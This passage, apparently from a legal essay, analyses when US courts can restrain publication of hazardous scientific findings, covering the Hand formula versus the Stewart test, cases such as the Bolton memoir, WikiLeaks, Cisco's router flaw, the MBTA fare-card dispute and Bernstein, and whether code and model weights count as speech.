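The following numbers are invented. A researcher wants to publish a method that could help someone cause a disaster with a million deaths. If she publishes, the chance of the disaster is 0.1 percent. If a court stops her, the chance is 0.08 percent, because other people may find the same thing. The expected number of deaths is the chance multiplied by the size of the disaster:

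- With publication: 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000
- With an order: 0.0008 × 1,000,000 = 800

The order saves 200 expected lives. It does not save the full 1,000, because most of the danger remains whatever the court does.

The government might win under the Hand formula. The formula doesn't specify how to weigh lives against speech, but a judge who believed these numbers could reasonably decide that saving 200 expected lives outweighs publishing one paper. She would also have to count the paper's benefits. If it would help doctors or engineers save 300 expected lives, the order would result in a net loss of 100.

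The government loses under the Stewart test. If the researcher publishes, there is a 99.9 percent chance that no disaster follows, so the government can't show that damage will "surely" result. The government also loses under Blackmun's version, because the harm is great but not certain. It may not even satisfy the ordinary test for a preliminary injunction, since *Winter* requires irreparable harm to be likely. The government would have to persuade the judge that exposing people to the risk is itself the harm.

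The next table changes the numbers to show how each rule responds.

| Change to the example | Chance if she publishes | Chance if a court stops her | Deaths in the disaster | Expected lives saved by the order | Stewart test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.08% | 1,000,000 | 200 | Fails |
| Others are unlikely to find the method | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 900 | Fails |
| Others are about to publish it | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 0 | Fails |
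| Secrecy delays a defense | 0.1% | 0.12% | 1,000,000 | −200 | Fails |
| The disaster is smaller | 0.1% | 0.08% | 10,000 | 2 | Fails |
| Both chances are fifty times higher | 5% | 4% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | Fails |
| The disaster is small but nearly certain | 99% | 5% | 100 | 94 | Probably passes, if the harm is direct and immediate |

The conflict is sharpest in the last two rows. A judge who follows Stewart would probably stop a publication to save an expected 94 lives but would refuse to stop one to save an expected 10,000, because she decides by the chance of harm after publication. Once the harm is grave enough to count as damage to the nation or its people, making it a thousand times worse does not change her decision.

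The Hand formula has a different weakness. The figure of 200 lives comes from the difference between two very small probabilities, and no expert can estimate these to a hundredth of a percentage point. If the true chance under an order is 0.1 percent instead of 0.08 percent, the order saves nobody. If it is 0.06 percent, the order saves 400 people. The judge needs to know how much an order would reduce the chance of a disaster, but the government's witnesses will probably talk about the chance itself, because it is the larger and more frightening number.

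### A claimed end of the world in court

Courts have come closest to weighing an extreme and improbable harm in a group of lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator in a 27-kilometer ring near Geneva. These suits were about running a machine, so the First Amendment played no part. In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, who had no lawyer, asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the collider from starting. They feared that its collisions might turn the Earth into a lump of exotic matter called a strangelet, create a small black hole that would swallow the planet, or set off a runaway reaction through particles called magnetic monopoles. CERN, the European laboratory that operates the collider, had reviewed its safety and found "no basis for any concerns".

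In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al.* (2008), Judge Gillmor dismissed a suit over the Large Hadron Collider without deciding who was right about the physics. The plaintiffs had relied on a statute requiring federal agencies to study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions". The United States had paid $531 million toward the collider, less than a tenth of its cost, and had no vote in running it, so Gillmor held that its involvement was not a major federal action and that she had no jurisdiction. She acknowledged that the disagreement among scientists was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in the political process.

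In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal on another ground, that Wagner lacked standing. Standing to sue in federal court requires an actual or credibly threatened injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Wagner had alleged at most that the experiments might have bad consequences, and "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. CERN was also not properly before the court, so an order would not have stopped the collider.

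Courts in Europe also avoided the question. A Swiss court dismissed one suit because treaties protect CERN from legal process, and the European Court of Human Rights turned down a request for emergency measures in an email that gave no reasons.

A private citizen who sued to stop a hazardous paper because it might lead to a catastrophe would probably fail in the same way. If the federal government sued, it could establish standing more easily, and the court could bind the researcher, who would be an American resident. The judge would therefore find it hard to avoid considering the evidence.

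### When every expert has a stake

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), law professor Eric Johnson asked what a judge should do if a collider case ever reached the merits. He found that each of the usual legal tools failed.

Expert testimony was the first problem. The few people who understood the physics either depended on the collider for their careers or believed that it might kill them. Judges normally screen scientific testimony by asking whether a theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether the field accepts it. But only the catastrophe the plaintiffs feared could confirm their theory. The field's acceptance of CERN's theory proved little, because the plaintiffs argued that the field had misjudged the risk of its own experiment. Running the collider would not settle the question quickly either, since a black hole might grow unnoticed for a long time.

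Johnson then applied a similar rule that Hand had devised for accidents, also called the Hand formula, which multiplies the probability of a loss by its size. Johnson first treated the loss of the Earth as infinite. The expected loss is then zero if CERN's phrase "no risk of any significance whatsoever" means a probability of zero, but infinite if it means one in a trillion.

Putting a finite value on extinction worked little better. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, had estimated the costs and benefits of an older accelerator on Long Island over ten years. He put its benefits at $2.1 billion, its costs at $1.7 billion, the yearly chance that it would end humanity at one in ten million, and the loss from extinction at $500 trillion after discounting. The expected loss from extinction over the ten years is then $500 million, which gives the project a net loss of $100 million. Posner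 admitted that he had plucked the yearly benefit, $250 million, "out of the air". Johnson raised it to $350 million, lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have left out Posner's doubling of the total to allow for future generations. Including it reduces the gain to about $950 million, which still supports his point that small changes to invented numbers reverse the answer.

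He proposed that judges examine the people and the process behind a scientific claim, under four headings:

- Theory: is the underlying science new or changing quickly?
- Workmanship: could there be mistakes in the data, assumptions or calculations?
- Credulity and neglect: does the organization discourage doubt or overlook warnings?
- Bias: who gains if the court believes the claim?

Johnson's model is the investigation of the space shuttle *Columbia*, in which investigators blamed NASA's culture as much as the piece of foam that broke the shuttle's heat shield. Generalist judges can examine a laboratory's culture too, because they can order it to hand over documents and make its managers testify. Johnson also noticed that one physicist had called the collider's risk "precisely zero" but had also written that nobody knows how gravity works at the smallest scales. A judge can see the tension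 between those statements without knowing physics. Johnson thought the collider case deserved serious consideration but took no position on whether a court should stop the collider.

His method would favor the researcher in a publication case. At the collider, the scientists were the ones claiming safety, so reasons to doubt them helped the people who wanted an injunction. When the government tries to stop publication of a hazardous finding, it has to prove the danger, and reasons to doubt its witnesses help the researcher. Her lawyers could ask how new the theory of harm is, whether anyone inside the agency disagreed, and how the agency's earlier warnings turned out. Officials were wrong in both the Pentagon Papers and the *Progressive* cases.

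This would have helped Warren, who decided on written statements alone. But Johnson's questions only help a judge decide how far to trust an estimate. If a careful agency with a good record puts the chance of disaster at 0.1 percent, the judge still has to decide whether that is high enough to justify an injunction.

### Whether a large enough harm can justify any order

Critics of the Hand formula object that it lets the government make up for weak evidence by describing a bigger disaster. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth comes to 800 expected deaths, which is more than the order in the example would save. Almost any work in biology or computer security could have a one-in-ten-million chance of causing extinction, and no witness could disprove it. *Dennis* shows the worry is realistic, since Hand upheld prison sentences for teaching a doctrine because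 he feared war and revolution.

Part of this objection applies only to misuse of the formula. The formula allows only as much restraint as is necessary to avoid the danger, so a court should count in the government's favor only the risk that an order would remove. If a one-in-ten-million chance that a paper leads to extinction counts in favor of an order, a similar chance that secrecy delays a cure or a defense must count against it. Treating extinction as an infinite loss makes the misuse worse, because any chance of extinction then outweighs everything else and the two sides cannot be compared.

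A harder problem is that the estimates may be wrong even if the judge does all this correctly. The order in the example lowers the chance of disaster by 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. If courts issued such orders routinely and the estimates were right, they would suppress 5,000 papers, on average, to prevent one disaster. Many people would accept that to save a million lives. But if officials overstated the reduction by a factor of 100, courts would suppress 500,000 papers for the same result, and probably nobody would discover the error. So the objection is strong when the probabilities are small and based on judgment, as they nearly always will be when the method is new.

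Defenders of the formula reply that a certainty rule ignores real risks of irreversible harm. Suppose publication carried a 50 percent chance of a million deaths, and a court order blocking it would cut that chance to nearly zero. The Stewart test, read literally, would still forbid the order because the deaths would not "surely" follow, and that result is hard to defend.

Judges act on smaller risks when speech is not involved. Johnson's best example is *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* (1946), in which a railroad in eastern Kentucky wanted to stop a mine from removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside. The trial judge refused because a landslide would kill people only if it coincided with a passing train. The Sixth Circuit reversed, accepting that the odds were against a disaster but writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at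 whatever odds".

That sentence cannot be the rule for publications. If any chance of death, however small, justified an injunction, a court could stop any paper with a conceivable link to a death. The coal case was different because the company had no constitutional right to remove pillars, and engineers on both sides could inspect the mountain. The case still shows that injunction law does not inherently require certainty. The Stewart test adds that requirement to protect speech, which means some real dangers will not be prevented.

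A certainty rule may also protect speech less than it appears to, because a judge who fears a catastrophe may find the rule satisfied anyway, as Warren did. A judge who openly applied a lower standard would at least have to state the probability she relied on, and an appeals court could check it.

The two rules are closer if a judge separates the chance of harm from the quality of the evidence for that chance. She can be certain that a revolver with one round in its six chambers carries a one-in-six risk, but not that a witness's intuitive estimate of 0.1 percent is right. Burger's "degree of certainty" in *Nebraska Press* can be read to require firm proof of a serious risk, which is close to Powell's "high likelihood". On that reading, a court could stop publication based on solid evidence of a 50 percent chance of mass death, but not based on a guess of 0.1 percent. The Supreme Court has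 not adopted this reading, which is hard to reconcile with Stewart's "surely" or Blackmun's "certain". A government lawyer with strong evidence of a probable catastrophe would have good reason to argue for it.

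## Whether an injunction would prevent the harm

A court should not silence someone if the harm will happen anyway. Chief Justice Burger made this principle part of prior restraint law in *Nebraska Press*, where his third question was how effectively a restraining order would prevent the danger. Judges can also apply the same principle without the First Amendment, through the ordinary injunction test or the rules on standing.

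An order against publication can fail because the information is already public, because people the order does not bind hold copies, because others discover the same thing independently, or because the lawsuit draws attention to information that few people would otherwise have noticed. Leaked documents usually spread through copies, but a technical finding can also be rediscovered, even if the person who first made it tells no one.

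### Books and leaked documents

In June 2020 the federal government tried to stop publication of a memoir by John Bolton, President Trump's former National Security Advisor, days before its release. Bolton had signed nondisclosure agreements, and the government claimed he had broken them by sending the book to his publisher before officials finished checking it for secrets. It asked a judge to forbid publication and to make Bolton tell the publisher to "retrieve and destroy" copies that other people already held. The government had not sued the publisher, Simon & Schuster, but expected an order against Bolton to bind the company too.

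Judge Royce Lamberth refused to block Bolton's book because the publisher had already shipped more than 200,000 copies within the country and thousands more to Europe, India and the Middle East, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Order* (2020). He refused even though he had read the government's secret evidence and concluded that Bolton had probably disclosed classified information. A CBS reporter had held a copy while questioning the White House press secretary. The government argued that an order could at least stop further spread, for example through the audiobook. Lamberth answered that anyone with a copy could put its contents online from a coffee shop. He relied on the ordinary injunction test and on standing, so he did not need to decide the First Amendment question. The book came out on June 23 as planned, according to the American Booksellers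 Association's *Judge Denies Trump Administration's Request to Halt Publication of Bolton Book*.

Lamberth's reasoning suits state secrets, because a foreign intelligence service needs only one copy. Other harms grow with the number of people who have the information. A trick for riding the subway free costs a city little if five people know it and a great deal if 50,000 do. A late order might still prevent much of that loss. A judge should therefore ask how much harm an order could still prevent before deciding that the first leak has made it useless.

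Bank Julius Baer's lawsuit against WikiLeaks shows an order failing after a judge granted it. On February 6, 2008, the Swiss bank and an affiliate sued the website, which publishes leaked documents, for posting records about the bank's clients. They claimed unfair business practices, interference with contracts and conversion (wrongful taking of property). Nobody appeared in court for WikiLeaks. Dynadot, the company that registered the site's web address, settled with the bank. On February 15, Judge Jeffrey White approved a permanent injunction that made Dynadot lock the address, and he temporarily barred WikiLeaks from displaying the clients' banking information.

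White ended both restraints two weeks later, after outside groups had filed objections. He found in *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2008) that the injunction had produced "exactly the opposite effect as was intended". Mirror sites (copies of a website hosted elsewhere) carried the documents in several countries, and more people learned where to look from news of the injunction. FindLaw's *Wikileaks Is Spared a Shutdown as a Federal Judge Reverses Course* adds that the original site had also stayed reachable. White also ended the restraints because he doubted that a federal court could hear a dispute that might be entirely between foreigners, and because he thought the order was broader than necessary. The banks then moved to drop the case (Digital Media Law Project, 2008).

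The mirrors would have made the order ineffective even if no newspaper had mentioned it. But the publicity left the bank's clients worse off than if the bank had done nothing, and an applicant can easily overlook this risk when seeking an emergency order.

### Two disputes over security flaws

Three years earlier, White had signed an order against a security researcher, Michael Lynn, though nobody had asked him to decide whether it would work. Lynn worked for Internet Security Systems (ISS), a network protection company, and had found a way to take control of Cisco routers, which direct internet traffic. ISS approved a talk about it at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, then changed its mind. The organizers let Cisco employees tear the presentation out of the printed conference materials. On July 27, 2005, Lynn resigned from ISS and gave the talk anyway.

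Cisco and ISS sued Lynn and the conference that day. His lawyer describes the claims in *An Insider's View of 'Ciscogate'* (Granick, 2005). ISS claimed copyright in the slides. Cisco claimed copyright in fragments of its code on the slides, and trade secret protection for what Lynn had learned by taking its software apart. The companies also accused him of breaking a nondisclosure agreement with ISS.

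By Thursday afternoon the parties had agreed on a permanent injunction, which White entered without ruling on any claim. It barred Lynn and the conference from further distributing the slides, the video or Cisco's code. Lynn also had to hand over his materials and name the people and websites he had given them to. He could still study Cisco products lawfully, according to The Register's *Settlement reached in Cisco flaw dispute* (2005). Granick thought the companies' case was weak, but she settled because Lynn was mostly willing to do what they asked, and because he was unemployed and the companies were rich.

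The order came a day after the audience heard the talk. *Legal threats continue over Lynn presentation slides* (McMillan and McCarthy, 2005) reported that ISS was soon making legal threats against people who hosted copies of the slides. LinuxSecurity described half a dozen researchers in Las Vegas who responded to what they saw as censorship by working out how to break into Cisco routers themselves. They knew from the talk that this was possible, which many experts had previously doubted.

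Cisco had already repaired the flaw and stopped distributing the vulnerable software, but Lynn worried that customers were not installing the new version because Cisco had not explained why they should. In its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)*, Cisco (2005) objected to how Lynn had disclosed the flaw and wrote that it had prepared another talk that would describe the flaw without helping attackers. If that talk was adequate, it would have addressed most of Lynn's concern. Granick never saw it, and the conference did not give Cisco the slot.

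The order against three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was contested from the start. Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa had studied the fare cards and tickets of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs Boston's subway. They planned to present their work on Sunday, August 10, 2008, at DEFCON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. They met MBTA and FBI officials the Monday before and later supplied a confidential report. On Friday the MBTA sued them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against computer intrusion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that represented the students, complained that they received no advance notice.

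Judge Douglas Woodlock, who was handling emergencies that weekend, held a hearing on Saturday, the day before the convention ended, while the students listened by phone. According to *MBTA v. Anderson, Transcript from Hearing on Aug. 9, 2008* (US District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2008), he barred them for ten days from providing information or code that would "assist another in any material way" to attack the fare system. He did not forbid the talk itself. He also let them say that someone had compromised the system, because he would not weigh embarrassment as a harm. But he thought they should have given the authority time to protect itself, and that waiting would do them little harm.

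The order could prevent little, because the slides had been available at the convention since Thursday. The MBTA's lawyer later said that the students had also posted them online at the end of June. The students' lawyers said that the slides left out a detail a forger would need, and that the students had never meant to reveal it. The MBTA would not rely on this assurance because the students had not handed over their software. Cindy Cohn, one of the students' lawyers, told the court that the MBTA had undermined its own request by putting the students' confidential report, which contained the missing detail, on the public docket.

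On August 19 Judge George O'Toole, who was assigned to the case, lifted the order and refused a five-month injunction. His reasons appear in the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *MBTA v. Anderson, Transcript from Hearing on August 19, 2008* (2008). He thought the statute probably covered people who send harmful code to a computer, but not people who give a lecture. He also found that the MBTA had not adequately shown the $5,000 loss the law requires. He assumed for the sake of argument that the students had unpublished information that could help forgers, so his ruling did not depend on their work being harmless. He added that publicity around the lawsuit had made the case for irreparable harm less clear than it was before the convention. Like Lamberth, he did not rule on the First Amendment question.

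### Why companies can win with a weaker danger

As Cisco's claims suggest, a company that fears for its revenue can sometimes get an injunction on grounds that the government could not use to prevent a much greater harm. Two cases about the same computer program illustrate this oddity.

The DVD Copy Control Association licenses the encryption that protects films on DVDs. In 1999 a program that defeated this encryption appeared on the internet. The association used California's trade secret law to sue Andrew Bunner and many other website operators who had posted the program. That law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. In 2000 a trial judge ordered the defendants not to republish the program or information derived from it. In 2001 a state appeals court, in an opinion by Premo, reversed the order as an unconstitutional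 prior restraint.

The California Supreme Court reversed that decision in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003). The court treated the injunction as protecting a property right rather than suppressing a message, so it applied a more lenient test than the one for prior restraints. According to Stanford CIS (2003), a law school center, the court considered the secrets "purely private information" without enough public importance to raise First Amendment concerns. The holding also rested on the assumption that the association had a valid trade secret claim.

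The California Court of Appeal (2004) then had to examine the evidence for that assumption, and rejected it. A law review note, *DVD Copy Control Ass'n v. Bunner*, recounts that the association had asked the court to dismiss the appeal as moot. The court refused and ruled for Bunner. LexPlug's case summary, *DVD Copy Control Ass'n Inc. v. Bunner*, explains that wide publication on the internet may destroy a trade secret, leaving nothing for an injunction to protect. Whether an injunction would work is therefore part of what the owner must prove under trade secret law, even if a court does not treat the order as a prior restraint.

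The federal case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), ended differently. Film studios had sued Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, over the same program under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids distributing tools that break copy protection. After a trial in 2000, Judge Lewis Kaplan permanently barred Corley from posting the program or knowingly linking to sites that offered it. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the order. It accepted that code is speech but held that the law was aimed at what the program did rather than at anything it expressed, so it too applied a more lenient test.

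Corley could point out that the program was already all over the internet. Kaplan thought that accepting this as a defense would create a perverse incentive, because anyone who expected an injunction would encourage others to copy the material first. Bolton's case supports Kaplan's concern, since the government's request failed because the book had shipped early. But Kaplan's reasoning justifies an order that enforces a right and deters other violations, not one whose only purpose is to prevent a catastrophe. If a dangerous method is already available everywhere, stopping one publisher protects nobody. The law can address the incentive through later penalties, and Lamberth warned that Bolton might still lose his profits and face prosecution.

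Critics of the private injunctions have good arguments. An order that forbids a particular program or formula identifies the speech by its content, whatever a court calls it. The Supreme Court placed the heavy burden on a private plaintiff in *Keefe*, and Procter & Gamble's commercial interest could not justify silencing *Business Week*. The newspapers won the Pentagon Papers case even though they knew that their source had taken the documents without permission. Granick worries that if a product's flaw could be a trade secret, a carmaker could forbid people to mention that its car explodes in rear-end collisions.

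Supporters reply that these orders leave everyone who has done nothing wrong free to study and discuss the subject. Trade secret law does not forbid independent discovery, and California's statute expressly allows reverse engineering. Copyright protects wording rather than facts, so ISS's claim to Lynn's slides could not by itself have stopped him from explaining the flaw in new ones. And damages cannot make published information secret again. In a separate opinion in *DVD Copy Control Ass'n, Inc. v. Bunner* (2003), Moreno read the majority as holding only that the First Amendment does not categorically forbid such orders. He would have ruled for Bunner without sending the case back.

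The reply is convincing for an employee who promised to keep a secret and sells it. It is weaker for Bunner, who had promised the association nothing. It also depends on the information being of little public concern, which is hard to argue about a flaw in equipment that carries internet traffic. The government cannot use this argument for an independent researcher's finding, because it has no property right in her work and she has broken no promise to it. It has to rely on the danger itself, so it must meet the much stricter standard for prior restraints.

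### When delay is enough

An order can be useful even if it keeps information secret only temporarily. A ship's sailing date, for example, loses most of its danger once the ship arrives. Information about a vulnerable system does too, if the owner can repair the system while the order is in force. The MBTA estimated that it needed five months to fix its tickets.

Other researchers are also less likely to rediscover the finding during a short order than a long one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that independent researchers find a certain flaw at random, on average once every two years. The chance that at least one of them finds it within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/2). Suppose also that a lawsuit triples the rate of discovery because skilled people learn from it that there is something to find.

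| Length of the order | Chance of rediscovery if the lawsuit attracts no attention | Chance if it triples the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 19% | 46% |
| 1 year | 39% | 78% |
| 5 years | 92% | More than 99% |

On these numbers, a five-month order that draws little attention will probably hold, but a five-year order will almost certainly fail. Attention more than doubles the risk of rediscovery during the five months. Not every rediscovery does harm, since the finder may be honest and report it. But one hobbyist's independent bomb design ended the *Progressive* injunction.

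Delay helps only if someone uses the time to reduce the risk. Cohn argued that the MBTA had used it to deny the problem, and EFF noted that the authority first admitted the weakness in papers filed the day before the second hearing. An order reduces the pressure to make repairs, because the owner no longer faces a publication date. Delay can also harm the people at risk if they need the information to protect themselves, as Lynn believed Cisco's customers did. A judge should therefore ask for a repair schedule and for evidence that users can stay safe without the withheld details.

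The MBTA's proposed *Order for Preliminary Injunction* (2008) is a useful starting point for drafting such an order. It covered only "non-public" material and would have expired on January 1, 2009. O'Toole turned it down because the statute probably did not apply, and he did not criticize its wording. A court with a sound legal basis for an order could improve on it in several ways:

- List the forbidden details in a sealed part of the order that the researcher and her lawyers can read. Woodlock's "in any material way" left the students to guess what would count as help. Rule 65 does not let a judge define the forbidden acts by referring to another document, so the list has to belong to the order itself.
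- Exempt anything that is already public or that someone else later publishes.
- Let the researcher announce that the flaw exists, which systems it affects and how serious it is. Woodlock allowed part of this, and White suggested something similar for the bank's records when he raised the possibility of redacting only the clients' identifying details.
- Set the end date from sworn evidence about the repair, and make the applicant justify any extension.
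- End the order early if the owner finishes the repair.

These limits reduce the burden on the researcher, but the order is still a prior restraint. Brennan's test covers even interim orders, and Stewart's wording does not exempt short ones. Lost subway fares would fall far short of either test.

A fixed period makes the government's case easier to state. The government has to prove that someone would use the finding to do grave damage before a particular repair is complete, and that the order would stop them, rather than predict what hostile readers might do over decades. Evidence that attackers are already looking for the same flaw would support the first point but weaken the second, because they might find it on their own. An order covering a weapon design, or another danger that nobody can repair, has no natural end date. A court would have to keep renewing it, and the chance that someone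 else has found the secret would rise with each renewal.

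## Papers, instructions, code and model weights as protected speech

The heavy presumption against prior restraints protects only speech. If a judge decides that the government is restraining a product or a service, the presumption does not apply, and ordinary evidence of danger is usually enough. Suppose a researcher discovers how to open a common electronic lock. She could publish a paper proving that the lock's cipher is weak, step-by-step instructions for opening the lock, a program that opens it, or the weights of an AI model she has trained to open locks. A burglar could use any of the four to get in, but the First Amendment does not protect them equally.

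Judges choose among three levels of review:

- If a rule regulates something other than speech, the government needs only a rational reason for it.
- If a rule is aimed at what a thing does but also burdens expression, judges apply intermediate scrutiny. The government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must restrict speech no more than that interest requires.
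- If a rule is aimed at what the words communicate, judges normally apply strict scrutiny, which demands a compelling interest and narrowly tailored means. If the rule also stops the words in advance, the government faces the presumption against prior restraints as well.

### Papers

Of the four, scientific papers have the strongest claim to First Amendment protection. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about the sale of pharmacy records to drug marketers, the Supreme Court wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". The government had argued in the *Progressive* appeal that the First Amendment does not cover technical information, but it dropped the case before the judges ruled.

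The government retreated again in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle. Export rules then treated strong encryption as a munition. According to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), the State Department refused him permission to share his program and the academic paper describing the method. After Bernstein sued, officials said they had not meant to restrict the paper.

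A paper does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is dangerous. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the government asked the Supreme Court to deny protection to videos of animal cruelty because their harm to society outweighed their value. Chief Justice Roberts called that kind of test "startling and dangerous". The Court limited the unprotected categories to those with a long history, such as obscenity, incitement and speech integral to a crime. Hazardous true information has never been one of them. A court can still restrain a protected paper, but only if the government meets the full burden of justifying a prior restraint.

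### Instructions

*Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), by the law professor Eugene Volokh, is the standard account of the next category. Volokh uses the term for any communication that makes it easier or safer for someone to commit a crime or another harmful act, or to get away with it, whether or not the speaker intends this. The category is very large and includes chemistry textbooks, newspaper stories about how burglars defeated an alarm, and most papers on computer security. Nearly all of this speech also has lawful readers, and a publisher cannot reach them without reaching a few criminals too.

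An obvious solution is to punish only speakers who intend the crime. Volokh doubted that it would work well. Few authors want their readers to commit crimes, and juries would have to guess at the motives of those who published dangerous material out of conviction or for money. He would instead protect crime-facilitating speech with three exceptions:

1. The speaker tells a few people whom she knows to be likely to use the information for a crime.
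2. The information has almost no lawful use, as with someone else's password.
3. The information could help cause extraordinary harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague, even if it is also useful to many honest people.

The third exception might cover the worst hazardous findings. But Volokh wrote five years before *Stevens*, and an exception based on the size of the harm looks much like the balancing that Roberts rejected. The government would do better to accept that the speech is protected and argue that the restriction meets the required standard.

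The leading appeals court decision on instructions is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (4th Cir. 1997). Paladin published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. James Perry bought it, and in 1993 he followed many of its instructions when he murdered a Maryland woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. The woman's former husband had hired him. The victims' families sued Paladin for helping Perry. Paladin argued that *Brandenburg* protected the book because it did not incite anyone to imminent crime.

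The Fourth Circuit let the suit go ahead. It held that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy, and that detailed instruction in murder is closer to aiding the killer. However, Paladin had made the unusual concession that it intended criminals to use the book, so that the judges could decide the legal question before trial. The court noted that few publishers would ever have that intent, and that merely foreseeing misuse would generally not make a publisher liable. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book. The case is also weak authority for an injunction because the suit was for damages.

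Congress drew a similar line in 1999, when it made it a crime to distribute information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction. The law applies only if the distributor intends someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence, or knows that a particular recipient intends to use it that way. A researcher who publishes to the world, hoping that engineers will fix a problem, meets neither condition.

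The Supreme Court came closest to the question in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). American groups wanted to teach a Kurdish organization, which the government had listed as terrorist, how to use international law and petition the United Nations. A federal statute forbade giving such organizations training or expert advice. The Court agreed that the statute restricted speech because of its content, since its application depended on whether the speech imparted a "specific skill". It still upheld the statute 6–3, writing that conclusions about national security must often rest on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence".

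That sentence is the government's best support for an order against hazardous instructions, because it allows for some of the uncertainty that defeated the government in the Pentagon Papers case. But the statute was a criminal law, not a prior restraint, and it covered only speech given to, or coordinated with, a listed group. Everyone remained free to speak independently, which includes posting a guide for anyone to read.

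### Source code

Programmers write and read programs as source code, which a computer can translate into object code, the ones and zeros it runs. A cryptographer can therefore learn an encryption method by reading source code, and someone who understands none of it can still use it to encrypt a message.

In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (9th Cir. 1999), two of three judges held that the First Amendment protected the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program. Judge Betty Fletcher compared the code to mathematicians' equations and economists' graphs. The government argued that it was restricting only what the code could do, but Fletcher answered that source code is written for people to analyze as well as for machines to run, and that it can be partly functional and still be expressive. She limited the ruling to cryptographic source code and said that much software is surely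 not expressive. Judge Nelson dissented, reasoning that exporting encryption code was mainly conduct because most people would use the code to encrypt things.

The decision never became binding law. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it when the full court agreed to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government relaxed its encryption rules, and the full court sent the case back without deciding the question. In 2003 a trial judge dismissed what remained of the case.

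In *Junger v. Daley* (6th Cir. 2000), Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter containing such code without a license, but not the same code in electronic form. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is an "expressive means" of exchanging information and ideas about programming. It chose intermediate scrutiny because the government was concerned with what the code did. The court sent the case back because the export rules had changed, so it did not decide whether national security justified the license requirement.

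Orin Kerr, another law professor, objected that the court's reason would protect everything. As Rozenshtein recounts, Kerr pointed out that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. His objection defeats the court's stated reason but is weaker against Fletcher's reasoning, because programmers read each other's code to learn methods, whereas people mostly buy padlocks to lock things.

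The courts later considered files for making weapons. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted plans for a plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. The State Department told the company to take the plans down until officials decided whether it needed an export license. The company complied, then sued and asked for a preliminary injunction against the department.

The Fifth Circuit refused by two votes to one in *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Department of State* (2016). The majority did not decide whether the files were speech. It compared the possible mistakes, as Judge Warren had in the *Progressive* case. If the court wrongly kept the files offline, the company's loss would end when it won. If it wrongly let them go online, nobody could get them back. Judge Edith Jones, dissenting, thought the department was imposing a prior restraint and had to justify it. (Rozenshtein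 describes the majority as upholding an injunction against distribution of the files, but what it upheld was the refusal of an injunction against the department.)

The case shows how a licensing rule can shift the burden from the government to the publisher. The government had to prove its case when it sued *The Progressive*, but Defense Distributed had to sue the government and so had to meet the ordinary injunction test itself. The majority never reached the heavy presumption against prior restraints.

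The State Department settled in 2018 and agreed to let Defense Distributed publish its gun files. Several states then sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change, mainly because officials had not followed required procedures. New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to people other than licensed manufacturers, a law the company also challenged. In 2020 the federal government moved most of these files to the Commerce Department, whose rules generally exempt published information but require a license to post gun files that are ready to use in a printer or milling machine. The same distinction makes sense under the First Amendment, because a person can learn from studying a drawing of a pistol, but a printer can follow a print-ready file without anyone studying it.

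### What a licensing scheme needs

A licensing scheme for speech must have the safeguards the Supreme Court set out in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required theaters to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it, and the state convicted him, although it admitted that the board would have approved the film. The Court reversed his conviction and let him challenge the law even though he had never applied for a license. People who disobey an injunction can rarely challenge it in their defense.

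Justice Brennan's opinion required three things:

1. The censor must bear the burden of proving that the film is unprotected.
2. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant the license or go to court to stop the film. Any restraint before the court rules may last only as long as a sound decision needs.
3. The court must decide promptly.

Other cases also require licensing laws to contain definite standards, so that officials cannot refuse whatever they dislike. Fletcher found that the encryption rules in *Bernstein* fell short of every requirement. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. The rules gave applicants no meaningful way to have a judge review a refusal.

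These safeguards do not apply to every permit. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a city could require permits for large events in its parks without these safeguards, because the rule did not depend on what anyone would say. The Court still required clear standards and access to the courts. A licensing scheme for AI models would therefore need Brennan's safeguards only if a court found that it regulated speech because of its content.

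### Model weights

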